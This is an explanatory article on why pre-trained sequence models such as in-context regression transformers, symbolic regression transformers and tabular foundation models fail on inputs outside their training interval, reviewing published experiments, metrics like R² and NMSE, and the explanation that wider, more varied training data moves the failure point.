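# Why pre-trained sequence models fail on inputs outside their training interval

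## Sequence models, sampling intervals and the meaning of out of range

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that takes a list of items and predicts what comes next, or what answer belongs to the list. Most sequence models are now transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which use an operation called attention to combine information from across the list. Developers pre-train a model on a large collection of examples and then apply it to new ones, often without changing it further. If the training examples came from a limited range of values, the model can be nearly perfect inside that range and fail just outside it. This is surprising because much simpler tools, such as a least-squares fit, can remain accurate there.

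Researchers study this problem mostly with small mathematical problems, because they can set the training range themselves and know the right answer both inside and outside it. Ordinary text is less suitable, since nobody can say exactly what range a large scrape of the internet covers or which continuation of a sentence is the correct one. Much of the evidence comes from in-context regression, where the model returns a number, and symbolic regression, where it returns a formula.

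### Training on synthetic problems

In both cases, a program generates the training data. It draws a random function and a set of inputs, computes the function's output at each input, and gives the model the resulting pairs as one problem. It repeats this millions of times, with a new function each time. The inputs commonly come from a fixed interval, called the pre-training interval, such as all numbers between -10 and 10.

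Some limit on the training interval is unavoidable. Many functions extend over the whole number line, but any finite sample covers only a bounded part of it, as Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*. Among the published transformers they examine, SymFormer's interval runs from -5 to 5, NeSymReS's from -10 to 10 and TF4SR's from 0.1 to 10. The interval is only one part of what they call the pre-training distribution, which also includes the set of formulas and how the points are distributed within the interval. For example, SymFormer's points are spread evenly, while TF4SR's are denser towards zero.

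The standard version of the recipe for in-context regression comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). The model receives a prompt of the form x1, y1, x2, y2, ..., xn, yn, x, where the pairs are the context and the final x is the query, and has to return the output for the query. Solving a new problem from examples in the input, without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Large language models do something similar with words. After the pairs "maison, house" and "chat, cat", a model can complete "chien" with "dog". In regression, the model predicts each output from the pairs that precede it, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of those predictions.

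Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on linear functions of 20 variables. Given 40 examples of a new function, the model had an error of 0.0006, compared with zero for least squares. Its training included 32 million functions, and answering with the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2, so the model is computing its answer from the examples in the prompt rather than looking up a stored function.

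Symbolic regression must find a formula that fits a given set of points, ideally one that a scientist can interpret. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pendulum that gradually comes to rest. A weighted sum of five cosines predicts its motion well, but the formula e^(-x)·cos(6x) also explains the motion as an oscillation multiplied by a decay.

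*End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers* (Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2022) trains a transformer for this task on functions built as random trees of operators, variables and constants, each evaluated at no more than 200 points. The transformer reads the points and writes the formula piece by piece, so cos(2.4242x) becomes the list cos, mul, +, 2424, E-3, x. Training compares these pieces with those of the true formula and does not directly measure how well the predicted formula fits the points.

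In *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022) used the same synthetic data to train two transformers. Given a number sequence such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, one continues the sequence (here with 22) and the other writes down the rule (add n to the previous term). On real-valued sequences from the same generator, with at most five operators in the rule, the rule-writing model predicted the next ten terms correctly 74% of the time, compared with 46% for the number-predicting model.

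All of these transformers are amortised predictors, meaning that the compute-intensive training happens once, over many problems, and each new problem then takes a single pass through the network. That pass does not optimise the answer for that problem, although some systems tune the constants afterwards. A search-based method has no pre-training interval because it starts afresh on every problem. Kahlmeyer and colleagues' method proposes many small expressions, tunes the constant in each by least squares, and keeps the expression that fits the points best.

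### One function, two tests

If a transformer is pre-trained on inputs from -5 to 5, any training example of the function y = x² has an output between 0 and 25.

In an out-of-range context, the model might receive points with x between 50 and 60 and have to predict the value at x = 55. The query is well within the range of the examples, so even averaging the nearest points would give a result close to the correct answer, 3,025. The problem is unusual only because its numbers are unlike those in training.

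In an out-of-range query, the model instead receives points from -5 to 5 and has to predict the value at x = 60. The context looks just like a training problem, but averaging the nearest points would now give about 25, when the right answer is 3,600. The model has to apply the rule far outside the range of its data. A model could pass either of these tests and fail the other, so saying only that it "fails out of range" is ambiguous.

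The two test beds also use the number 60 differently. In-context regression feeds 60 into the network as part of the prompt. In symbolic regression, the network receives only the points and returns a formula, and the user then substitutes 60 into that formula. If the network correctly returns x², the answer is exact however far the input is from those points.

For a least-squares fit of a quadratic, a + bx + cx², the two tests are equally easy. Any three exact points on y = x² give a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, whether they come from [-5, 5] or [50, 60]. This depends on choosing quadratics as the formula family, the set of functions the method can return. Infinitely many other curves pass through the same three points.

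Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, make this behaviour a standard for transformers: a model must give the right answer for any query, given any examples that determine the function within its family. The usual definition of success requires only a low average error on functions and inputs drawn from stated distributions. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up, which draws the context and the query from the same distribution. A model can satisfy the usual definition and still fail both tests above.

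A milder kind of out-of-range query lies outside the range of the examples but inside the pre-training interval. With y = x², the context might run from -5 to 0 and the query might be 4. Garg and colleagues ran a 20-variable version of this test by fixing the sign of each variable across the whole context, so that the query almost always fell in a different region. With 40 examples, the error rose from 0.0006 to 0.004, which is still close to the error of least squares. So, at least for linear functions, a query away from the examples does not by itself make the model fail.

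### What can leave the training range

The function may also have larger coefficients than any in training, which produces larger outputs from ordinary inputs. The sequence may be longer than any the model has processed. The table shows each change in the running example, for a model trained on at most 200 points and on functions with small coefficients.

| What changes | Function | Context inputs | Context outputs | Number of points | Query | Correct answer |
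|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | x² | -5 to 5 | 0 to 25 | 100 | 3 | 9 |
| Context inputs | x² | 50 to 60 | 2,500 to 3,600 | 100 | 55 | 3,025 |
| Query | x² | -5 to 5 | 0 to 25 | 100 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Coefficient | 100x² | -5 to 5 | 0 to 2,500 | 100 | 3 | 900 |
| Sequence length | x² | -5 to 5 | 0 to 25 | 1,000 | 3 | 9 |

These changes tend to occur together. Moving the context to [50, 60] also shifts the outputs, and moving only the query still pushes the correct answer far above anything the model produced for this function in training. When a model fails, it may not be obvious which unfamiliar number caused the failure.

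Experimenters deal with this by keeping as much as possible fixed. In their main tests, Naim and colleagues train on inputs and coefficients between -1 and 1, then widen only the range of the coefficients. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) isolates the query by keeping the context as it was in training and drawing the query from a normal distribution three times as wide. Researchers call a change in the input distribution between pre-training and testing covariate shift, a term that *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) applies to the context inputs.

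Results from Garg and colleagues show why the separation matters. Tripling the inputs of a linear function triples its outputs, and so does tripling its coefficients. Yet with 40 examples, the model's error was 0.58 when the inputs were tripled and 0.028 when the coefficients were tripled, so large outputs alone cannot explain the gap. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) found a similar division by mathematically analysing a simplified one-layer transformer, which tolerates several kinds of shift but not a shift in the distribution of the context inputs.

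Symbolic regression needs the same care, because the data points and the points used to test the finished formula can come from different regions. Voigt and colleagues vary these two regions independently. They draw the data from the full pre-training domain, a smaller box inside it, or a box entirely outside it. For each choice, they test the formula on one set of points from the same region as the data and another set from a different region. The smaller box is useful because its points all lie within the pre-training domain but cover less of the function than the model usually receives.

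Length differs from other ways of being out of range because every number in the prompt can still lie within the training interval. Performing correctly on sequences longer than any in training is called length generalisation. The transformer of Kamienny and colleagues does not perform satisfactorily on more than 200 points, its limit in training, even though extra points should only make a formula easier to identify. To work around this, they split larger datasets at random into bags of 200. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) also treats length separately from shifts in a task's parameters, and adds a category for new combinations of familiar operations.

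### Scoring the answers

R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that a prediction explains. Take the points x = 1, 2 and 3, where y = x² gives 1, 4 and 9, and suppose a method returns the straight line 4x - 3, which gives 1, 5 and 9. The squared errors add up to 1, and the squared distances of the true outputs from their mean add up to about 32.7, so R² is 1 - 1/32.7, or about 0.97. Always predicting the mean scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0, with no lower limit. Kamienny and colleagues set R² to 0 in pathological cases so that one terrible prediction doesn't dominate an average. That is reasonable, but it means that a very bad prediction can count the same in the average as always predicting the mean.

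Normalised mean squared error, or NMSE, is the mean squared error divided by the mean square of the true outputs. For the same straight line it is 1/98, or about 0.01. Lower scores are better, and always predicting zero scores exactly 1. If the function becomes 100x² and the predictions also become 100 times larger, the mean squared error rises by a factor of 10,000 but the NMSE does not change. Naim and colleagues report NMSE to show that rising error is not just a by-product of larger targets.

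Recovery rate, which applies only to symbolic regression, is the share of problems for which a method returns a formula equivalent to the true one. A method that recovers 36 of 144 formulas from SRBench, the field's standard benchmark, has a recovery rate of 25%. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) recently expanded SRBench to cover nearly twice as many methods. Voigt and colleagues count a formula as recovered if its difference from the true formula, or its ratio to it, simplifies to a constant. If the true formula is y = x², then x·x and 1.02x² both pass, but x² + 0.01x fails, even though its R² on [-5, 5] is above 0.9999 and it is off by only 0.6 at x = 60. Kahlmeyer and colleagues call full recovery a very strict measure and also give credit for recovering parts of a formula.

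A model can have a high R² on a short interval and still be badly wrong outside it. Between 50 and 60, the curve y = x² is almost straight, and the line 110x - 3,017 fits evenly spread points there with an R² of 0.9994. At x = 3 the same line gives -2,687, but x² is 9. R² correctly measures the fit between 50 and 60, but many different functions can look alike over a short stretch.

A formula with enough adjustable constants can also fit well without the right structure. Voigt and colleagues tested this on E2E, the transformer of Kamienny and colleagues. They took the formula E2E returned for one two-variable physics problem and re-tuned only its 12 constants to fit other two-variable problems in the set. The average R² was 0.989, although the problems involve different physical laws. An ordinary cubic polynomial, with 10 constants, scored 0.996.

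## How far performance falls outside the training interval

How much performance drops depends on what the model must output and on which numbers leave the training interval. In 2022, d'Ascoli and colleagues tested their two transformers for number sequences, one that writes down the rule and one that continues the sequence, and found both a large drop and a negligible one in a single experiment.

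### Number sequences with larger first terms

To make a training sequence, the generator draws a random rule with up to ten operators, draws the first terms from between -10 and 10, and applies the rule to compute another 5 to 30 terms. Test sequences are generated the same way, except that their first terms come from between -100 and 100, so the rules are no more complex than in training. For example, adding n to the previous term gives 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 when the sequence starts at 1, and 57, 58, 60, 63, 67, 72 when it starts at 57.

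The table, from d'Ascoli and colleagues, gives the share of sequences each model predicted correctly. A prediction counts as correct if each of the next ten terms is within 1% of its true value.

| Sequences | What the model returns | First terms from -10 to 10 | First terms from -100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers | Rule | 80.3% | 30.5% |
| Integers | Next terms | 75.5% | 67.4% |
| Real numbers | Rule | 60.7% | 27.9% |
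| Real numbers | Next terms | 60.4% | 60.2% |

Outside the training interval, the rule-writing model lost more than half of its accuracy on both integer and real-number sequences. The number-predicting model lost about a tenth of its accuracy on integers and almost none on real numbers. On integers, the rule-writing model went from slightly more accurate than the number-predicting model to less than half as accurate.

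Unfamiliar numbers cannot fully explain the drop in performance. Later terms in the training sequences could be as large as 10^100, so training included many numbers between 10 and 100. The encoding also represents every integer below 10,000 as a sign and a single symbol, so 57 has the same representation in any position. However, training did not include sequences that combined a large first term with the terms that follow from it.

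The gap between the two models may come from how they fail. A number-predicting model can continue a sequence only roughly and still get close to the right values, and a 1% tolerance allows larger errors when the numbers are large. An error of 0.3 is too big for a term near 10 but acceptable for a term near 50. A wrong rule is less likely to produce nearly correct values. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that when the rule-writing model fails, its formula misses the terms in the prompt as well as the terms that follow, and a mistake in a single operator can make the formula wildly wrong.

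These figures probably understate the drop. The wider range contains the old one, so about a tenth of the sequences with a single first term still start between -10 and 10. The generator can also produce rules that depend only on position, such as n², which have no first terms to change. Even so, the results are milder than the claim by d'Ascoli and colleagues that "the model will inevitably fail" on an example their generator could not have produced. The number-predicting model handled real-valued sequences equally well in both ranges.

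### Formula recovery inside and outside the pre-training domain

Three years later, Voigt and colleagues made a broader comparison of several published symbolic regression transformers and methods without pre-training. They used the 144 SRBench formulas whose true form is known, most of them from physics, and drew 255 uniformly distributed points from each.

With several variables, the pre-training interval becomes a box with one side per variable. E2E's box has no strict limits, but more than 99% of its training points lie between -3 and 3 in each variable. The table shows recovery rates for each of the three sources of data points. PySR and Operon are search-based programs. Operon is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the better ones.

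| Method | Type | Points from the whole domain | Points from a smaller box inside it | Points from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | Pre-trained transformer | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| SymFormer | Pre-trained transformer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| E2E | Pre-trained transformer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PySR | Search | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Operon | Search | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Polynomial regression | Classical fit | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

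NeSymReS recovers about 45 of the 144 formulas from points inside its training interval and about 6 from points outside it. SymFormer recovers about 17 inside its interval and none outside. Polynomial regression recovers more formulas from points outside the training interval than any of the three transformers.

SRBench lowers these models' scores even inside the training interval, because some of its formulas have as many as ten variables. NeSymReS handles at most three and SymFormer at most two, and every formula over the limit counts as a failure. On the formulas NeSymReS can handle, its recovery rate falls from 0.62 to 0.49 to 0.08 as the points move out of the training interval. SymFormer's rate on the formulas it can handle falls from 0.52 to 0.24 to 0.00. Both models therefore perform much better inside the interval than the table suggests, but their performance drops by about the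 same proportion outside it as in the table.

Recovery also gives no partial credit, so a model could score poorly while still returning formulas that are nearly right. To check this, Voigt and colleagues measured how many parts the returned formula shares with the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. NeSymReS scored 0.25 inside its domain and 0.12 outside, while PySR fell only from 0.46 to 0.43. So outside its domain, NeSymReS mostly returns formulas with a different structure, rather than the right structure with a small error.

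NeSymReS and SymFormer lose some recovery even in the smaller box, where every input value is within the training interval. A smaller box can leave out part of a function's shape. For y = x², points from 6 to 8 show one rising stretch but not the bottom of the curve. PySR's recovery barely changes in the smaller box, so the points usually still contain enough information to identify the formula. The transformers need points from more of the function than a search does, or at least from the part they usually received in training.

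#### What else changes in the outside boxes

The search methods also decline slightly. PySR loses about seven formulas between the first and last columns, and Operon loses about nine. Neither method has a pre-training interval, so the outside boxes must be somewhat harder in themselves, and this must also account for a small part of the transformers' drop.

The outside boxes differ from the training domain in size and shape as well as position. Voigt and colleagues drew a point between -100 and 100 in each variable and a side length between 1 and 200, and discarded any box that overlapped the pre-training domain. NeSymReS's domain is 20 wide, so an outside box could be a narrow strip or an area many times larger than the training domain, and its inputs could be ten or more times as large as any in training. A box also counts as outside if it misses the domain along just one variable. For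 example, a two-variable box that runs from 20 to 60 in the first variable and from -15 to 25 in the second would qualify for NeSymReS, even though the second range covers the entire training interval. The average recovery rate does not separate the effects of these differences.

The table below gives R² for the returned formulas, first on new points from the same box as the data and then on points from a different region.

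| Method | Near the data, data inside the domain | Near the data, data outside | Away from the data, data inside the domain | Away from the data, data outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| E2E | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| PySR | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Linear regression | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Linear regression can only fit straight lines and planes, and its score near the data triples when the data come from outside the domain. Many of the formulas must be closer to linear there, as y = x² is between 50 and 60. Nearly linear data are easier to fit, but they make it harder to identify the formula that produced them. PySR's results are consistent with this, since its R² near the data goes up in the outside boxes while its recovery rate goes down.

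This makes E2E's results harder to interpret. Its R² near the data is 0.56 inside the domain, 0.60 in the smaller box and 0.56 outside, and Voigt and colleagues conclude that its accuracy does not degrade. But if the outside data are easier to fit, a good method's score should rise there. E2E's does not, so it may be losing some accuracy despite the steady score.

E2E's formulas are also much less accurate away from the data, wherever the data come from. Voigt and colleagues illustrate this with the force on a charge in an electric field, F = qE. Given points from a smaller box inside its domain, E2E returned 1.01qE + 0.002q⁴ + 0.002E³. This formula gives 1.014 instead of 1 when q and E are both 1, and 123 instead of 100 when they are both 10. The two extra terms are too small to notice near the data, but they grow faster than the correct one.

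#### Moving the points without changing the formula or the width

A smaller experiment in the same study avoids the problem of the mixed boxes. Voigt and colleagues shifted the input points for y = x² by a fraction of the training interval's width, without widening the interval, and repeated each setting 50 times. NeSymReS and SymFormer recovered the formula reliably from unshifted points, but recovery collapsed after even a small shift. Widening the interval had the same effect on these two models, although TF4SR could still recover the formula after some widening. A change of position is therefore enough to cause the failure, even for such a simple formula.

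To see how the drop depends on distance, they also trained their own transformer on inputs from -10 to 10 and tested it on data from a series of increasingly distant shells around that box. The model's recovery fell to nearly zero in the nearest shell, only 10 units beyond the box, and stayed there out to 90 units. (A version that rescales its inputs lost performance more gradually.) An explanation has to account for this pattern, because a gradual loss of precision as the numbers grew should have made the nearest shell noticeably easier than the furthest.

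### Polynomials with larger coefficients

Recovery rates show only roughly where a decline begins. In-context regression is more precise because the model outputs a number, and the error in that number can grow by any amount.

Naim and colleagues trained six transformers, one for each polynomial degree from 1 to 6. Each has 12 layers and was trained on 32 million freshly generated problems. The main test keeps the inputs between -1 and 1, as in training, and draws the coefficients from between -σ and σ. Setting σ to 1 reproduces the training conditions, and setting it to 10 allows coefficients up to ten times larger. A polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, so they score only predictions where the prompt contains enough points to determine the function.

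The table shows the results for straight lines. It includes kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts the output at a new input from the outputs at similar inputs.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, mean squared error | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| Transformer, NMSE | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
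| Kernel ridge regression, mean squared error | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.230 |
| Least squares | exact | exact | exact | exact | exact | exact |

The transformer's mean squared error is about three million times larger at σ = 10 than at σ = 1. Larger outputs explain only part of this increase, because the normalized error (NMSE) also rises, from almost zero to 0.65. At σ = 10, the transformer's error is only about a third lower than the error from always predicting zero.

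The comparison with least squares is fair in one important respect, because the transformer was trained only on straight lines, which are all that least squares can return here. The prompts also contained up to 40 exact points, far more than the two needed to determine a line.

Naim and colleagues describe the pattern as a "cliff-shaped collapse", though whether it looks like a cliff depends on the scale. The NMSE rises about a thousandfold from σ = 1 to σ = 2, but the typical error at σ = 2 is 0.2, for outputs with a typical size of about 1.3, so the predictions are still usable for many purposes. After that the NMSE climbs steadily. The predictions therefore stop being nearly exact as soon as the coefficients leave the interval, but they remain useful as rough estimates somewhat further out.

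The averages also mix functions from inside and outside the training range. At σ = 2, a quarter of the test lines have both coefficients between -1 and 1, as in training. This share falls to a ninth at σ = 3 and a hundredth at σ = 10. The error on lines outside the training range must therefore be somewhat higher than the averages in the table, especially at σ = 2.

Among the six transformers, the error inside the training range is about 100 times as large for degree 6 as for degree 1, which is unsurprising because degree 6 has seven coefficients to work out instead of two. Outside the range, most of this difference disappears. At σ = 10, the NMSE is between 0.53 and 0.68 for every degree. Naim and colleagues argue that an ordinary regression algorithm would not behave like this, because its errors should depend on how difficult each problem is. The similar errors suggest that the failure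 depends more on the size of the numbers than on the mathematics of the particular task.

#### Why the kernel comparison matters

Some researchers have proposed that transformers learn from examples in a prompt by carrying out a kernel method internally. The comparison with kernel ridge regression tests this directly.

Kernel ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of the example outputs, with weights that depend only on the inputs. If every output becomes ten times larger, the prediction does too, and the squared error becomes 100 times larger. The results fit this closely, with the error rising from 0.002 to 0.230 for the usual bell-shaped kernel and from 0.000022 to 0.0023 for a polynomial kernel. Relative to the size of the outputs, these methods hardly degrade, although Naim and colleagues describe them as degrading smoothly.

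If the transformer were carrying out one of these methods, its NMSE would be roughly the same at every σ. Instead, the transformer is more accurate than both versions at σ = 1 and less accurate than both at σ = 2. This rules out the specific kernel methods in the comparison, but not every algorithm that a transformer might approximate only inside its training range.

### Inputs that move without getting larger

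In all of these tests, except for some of the shifts in the y = x² experiment, inputs outside the training range also involve larger numbers. But error can also rise when the inputs are no larger in magnitude than those in training. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer on straight lines with inputs from 0 to 1 and tested it on inputs from -1 to 0. The model was accurate on the training interval, but its error rose sharply once the inputs fell below zero.

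This is a small change. Flipping the sign of the input to a straight line has the same effect as flipping the sign of its slope, so the line 0.3 + 0.5x at x = -0.4 has the same value as 0.3 - 0.5x at x = 0.4. If the slopes ranged from -1 to 1, as in the main experiments, both lines are equally typical of the training data. The outputs would then cover the same range as before, and the training outputs would already include negative numbers, so only the minus sign in front of the inputs would be new.

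A related test left a gap in the training coefficients. The slopes and intercepts were drawn from between -1 and 0 or between 1 and 2, and the inputs came from between 0 and 1. The test function was 1.5x + 1.5, whose coefficients are both well within the training ranges. The test inputs were then moved gradually out of the training interval. Predictions were accurate inside the interval but failed abruptly once the inputs left it, although the function was still the same straight line.

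Failure therefore does not require larger magnitudes, though they may well make it worse. Both tests use only straight lines, and neither shows how the result depends on the number of examples or the width of the training interval. They still count against any explanation that relies only on the network reaching a maximum output value.

### A nonlinear test with ten inputs

Polynomials of one variable are very different from the data people normally use regression for, so Naim and colleagues also tested functions with ten inputs, each defined by a small random neural network. Each problem uses a new network, and the transformer receives up to 100 examples of that network's inputs and outputs. Training inputs again lie between -1 and 1.

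Even under training conditions, the transformer was far from perfect on this task, with an NMSE of 0.229. Widening the range of inputs to between -3 and 3 raised the NMSE to 0.768. It then stayed close to 1, the score for always answering zero, as the range widened further. In a separate test, multiplying the outputs by a constant without changing the inputs raised the error less. The NMSE reached a similar level, 0.792, only when the outputs were ten times larger.

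The first result is more striking because of how the small networks scale. They contain no constant terms, and their only nonlinear step replaces negative values with zero, so multiplying all ten inputs by 3 multiplies the output by exactly 3. The widened problem is therefore the training problem in different units, like lengths measured in feet instead of yards. A method that worked equally well in any units would have scored 0.229 at every width.

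Garg and colleagues found the same order with linear functions, where tripling the inputs harmed performance far more than tripling the coefficients. Here, changing the inputs and outputs together by a factor of 3 harms performance about as much as changing the outputs alone by a factor of 10. The two studies used different kinds of function, so their agreement is some evidence that transformers are particularly sensitive to the range of the inputs.

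### Tabular foundation models on real data

People already use models of this kind, such as tabular foundation models, on real data. A tabular foundation model is a pre-trained network that predicts one column of a table from the others, using the labelled rows as context. The ten-input test above imitates part of the synthetic training data of TabPFN, one of the best-known tabular foundation models.

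Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models on three datasets. For each dataset, the models received context from one group of people and made predictions for new members of that group and for a second group. They predicted whether American adults voted, with the Southern states held out; whether children had high levels of lead in their blood, with households split by poverty level; and whether borrowers repaid a home equity loan, with the share who repaid differing between the two groups.

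The study scores the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The reported drops between groups range from 0.003 on the voting data to 0.060 on the lead data. On the voting data, almost all the models scored between 0.88 and 0.90 for the familiar regions and slightly lower for the South.

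These drops are far smaller than those in the synthetic tests, but the two kinds of test measure different things. A voter in Georgia has an age and an education level that also occur in Ohio, so the numbers in the table mostly stay within their usual ranges. The states differ in how common each combination is and perhaps in how it relates to voting. Only the lead dataset separates the groups by a numerical quantity, the household's poverty level. It also produced the largest drop, but with three datasets this could easily be a coincidence.

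The evidence for a general decline is also weaker than the study's summary implies. Loza and colleagues state that all nine models degrade under every type of shift, but their breakdown includes cases where a model did slightly better on the new group. The average drop for each model family was about 0.012 to 0.019. The loan data have only 278 test rows from the familiar group, and a score of around 0.72 on a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.03, even if the two outcomes are equally common. Many of the differences on that dataset could therefore be noise.

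Loza and colleagues also compare models by their pre-training data. They find that models trained on real tables score higher than those trained on synthetic ones, but their scores drop by at least as much. This comparison is weak because they count Google's TabFM as trained on real data but describe its training data as synthetic. They also did not test a regression or a tree-based model on the same splits, so some of the decline may occur because some groups' outcomes are harder for any method to predict.

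## First explanation: the training data covered too little

The simplest explanation is that the training data included no examples from the region where the model fails. Training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce errors on the training problems. If every input lies between -1 and 1, predictions at 3 can be badly wrong without affecting the training score. On this view, the network itself is fine, and wider and more varied data would fix the problem. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that their rule-writing model lost more than half of its accuracy on sequences with larger first terms, and they called training on a larger range an "easy fix".

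This explanation also accounts for failures that involve no large numbers. A transformer trained on straight lines with inputs from 0 to 1 failed on inputs from -1 to 0, which makes sense if performance depends on whether training included that region. If the explanation is right, widening the training interval without changing the network should move the point of failure outward.

### Widening the interval

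Naim and colleagues tested this prediction on straight lines. They trained four otherwise identical transformers, drawing both the inputs and the coefficients from a different range for each. They then tested all four on inputs between -1 and 1, with coefficients between -σ and σ. The table shows the mean squared error.

| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
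| -1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| -5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| -10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| -100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,374 | 2,472 | 2,318 | 2,093 |

At σ = 5, widening the training range from [-1, 1] to [-5, 5] cuts the error from 4.29 to 0.03. Both models have the same architecture and training procedure, so a transformer of this design can handle coefficients of that size. The model trained on [-1, 1] fails on them because of its training data.

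The wider model then deteriorates outside its own training range. Its error rises about fiftyfold between σ = 5 and σ = 10, to an NMSE of roughly 0.04. The narrow model's NMSE at twice its training range was 0.02, so the boundary has moved outward roughly in proportion to the training range. Large outputs can't explain the wider model's decline, because the test outputs at σ = 10 never exceed 20 and the model's training outputs went up to 30.

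Widening the training interval also makes the models less accurate near the centre. At σ = 1, the model trained on [-10, 10] has an error of 0.13, almost a third of the mean square of the outputs. The model trained on [-100, 100] is typically off by 47 on lines whose values never exceed 2.

One likely reason is the training objective. Squared error penalizes a miss of 47 equally whether the right answer is 2 or 10,000. For lines with inputs and coefficients up to 100, the typical output size is about 3,300, so an error of 47 is only 1.4% of it. The same calculation gives about 1% for the models trained on [-5, 5] and [-10, 10], and about 0.5% for the narrow model. The widened models are therefore about equally precise relative to their own training outputs, but that precision is useless for lines with small outputs.

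Every number in the test lies within the wider models' training ranges, but their training almost certainly never included a full prompt with all its inputs between -1 and 1. If 40 inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from [-5, 5], the chance that they all fall between -1 and 1 is about 1 in 10^28.

Naim and colleagues do not count the [-100, 100] model's failure as evidence of an architectural limit, because the wider range also greatly increases the scale and variance of the outputs. They conclude that a wider range delays the degradation but does not eliminate it. This conclusion is fair, although they kept the training budget fixed. A longer run, or an objective that measured errors relative to output size, might have preserved more accuracy near the centre.

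More data from the original interval seems less likely to help. Naim and colleagues measured the narrow model's error inside that interval every 20,000 training steps and found that it eventually stopped falling, even though every step used new problems. They infer that longer training is unlikely to help outside the interval either, but they did not track the error there.

### How varied the training tasks must be

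No training set can cover the whole number line, so the coverage explanation is much more useful if a model trained on part of a space can handle the rest. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested this with linear functions of ten variables.

Each function multiplies the ten inputs by ten weights and adds up the results. Goddard and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1, so every function corresponds to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They choose one point as the pole and draw the training functions from a cap around it, which contains every point within a chosen angle of the pole. At 15° the functions are all similar, and at 180° the cap is the whole sphere. Task diversity here means how much the training functions can differ, rather than how many there are.

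Twelve transformers were trained on caps of a sphere, from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and each was tested on narrow bands at different distances from the pole. Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° performed well inside the cap and worse outside it. For caps of about 120° or larger, the error was low in every band, including the one on the opposite side of the sphere. Adding noise to the outputs moved this transition to about 135°.

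The models on the two sides of the transition also behave differently inside their own caps. With only a few examples, the narrow-cap models are more accurate than least squares because their method uses the fact that the weights are near the pole. The wide-cap models perform much like least squares at every context length, although their error does not fall to exactly zero after ten noiseless examples. Wider training therefore replaces a specialised method with a more general one. The specialised method is still a reasonable result of narrow training, since it is the best choice if every future problem comes from the cap.

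Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of training functions as well, from 4 to 2,048, and trained 480 models in total. Their phase diagram, a map of which combinations succeed, has three regions:

- With too few functions, the model fits the training functions but fails on new ones, even inside the cap.
- With many functions from a narrow cap, it handles new functions inside the cap but not outside.
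- With many functions from a wide cap, it handles new functions anywhere on the sphere.

The number of training functions needed depends on the width of the cap. A few functions spread over a wide cap leave large gaps, and models trained on them do badly even inside the cap.

The transition stayed near 120° for models with two, three and ten layers, and also when the functions had fewer variables. This is some of the best evidence for the coverage explanation, because the same kind of network generalises or fails depending only on its training functions. Similar transitions appeared in a classification task and in regression on small neural networks, although the angle ranged from about 60° to 135°.

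#### How far the models had to generalise

The result is less dramatic than "training on part of the space" suggests, because a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions. The share of the surface is probably not what matters, since the cap covers only 75% in three dimensions and the transition stays at about the same angle. Every function outside a 120° cap is also the exact negative of one inside it, but this can't fully explain the result, because the same is true of a 90° cap, which isn't wide enough.

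More importantly, the functions missing from training are no larger than those included, because all the weight vectors have the same length and the inputs always come from the same distribution. When Goddard and colleagues did vary the length, models trained on caps of at least about 45° generalised to shorter weight vectors, which lie inside the sphere. They do not report the same success for longer ones, which would be closer to the coefficient tests of Naim and colleagues.

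The evidence on moving the inputs is weaker. Goddard and colleagues cite a study by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz in which transformers failed when the inputs were moved, and suggest that the training inputs were not varied enough. They also found a transition in their own test of input diversity, but describe it as noisy.

#### New combinations of familiar functions

Variety also seems to help less when the test requires a new kind of function. Goddard and colleagues contrast their results with those of Yadlowsky and colleagues, whose transformers were trained on a variety of tasks but largely failed when the relationship between inputs and outputs changed after training.

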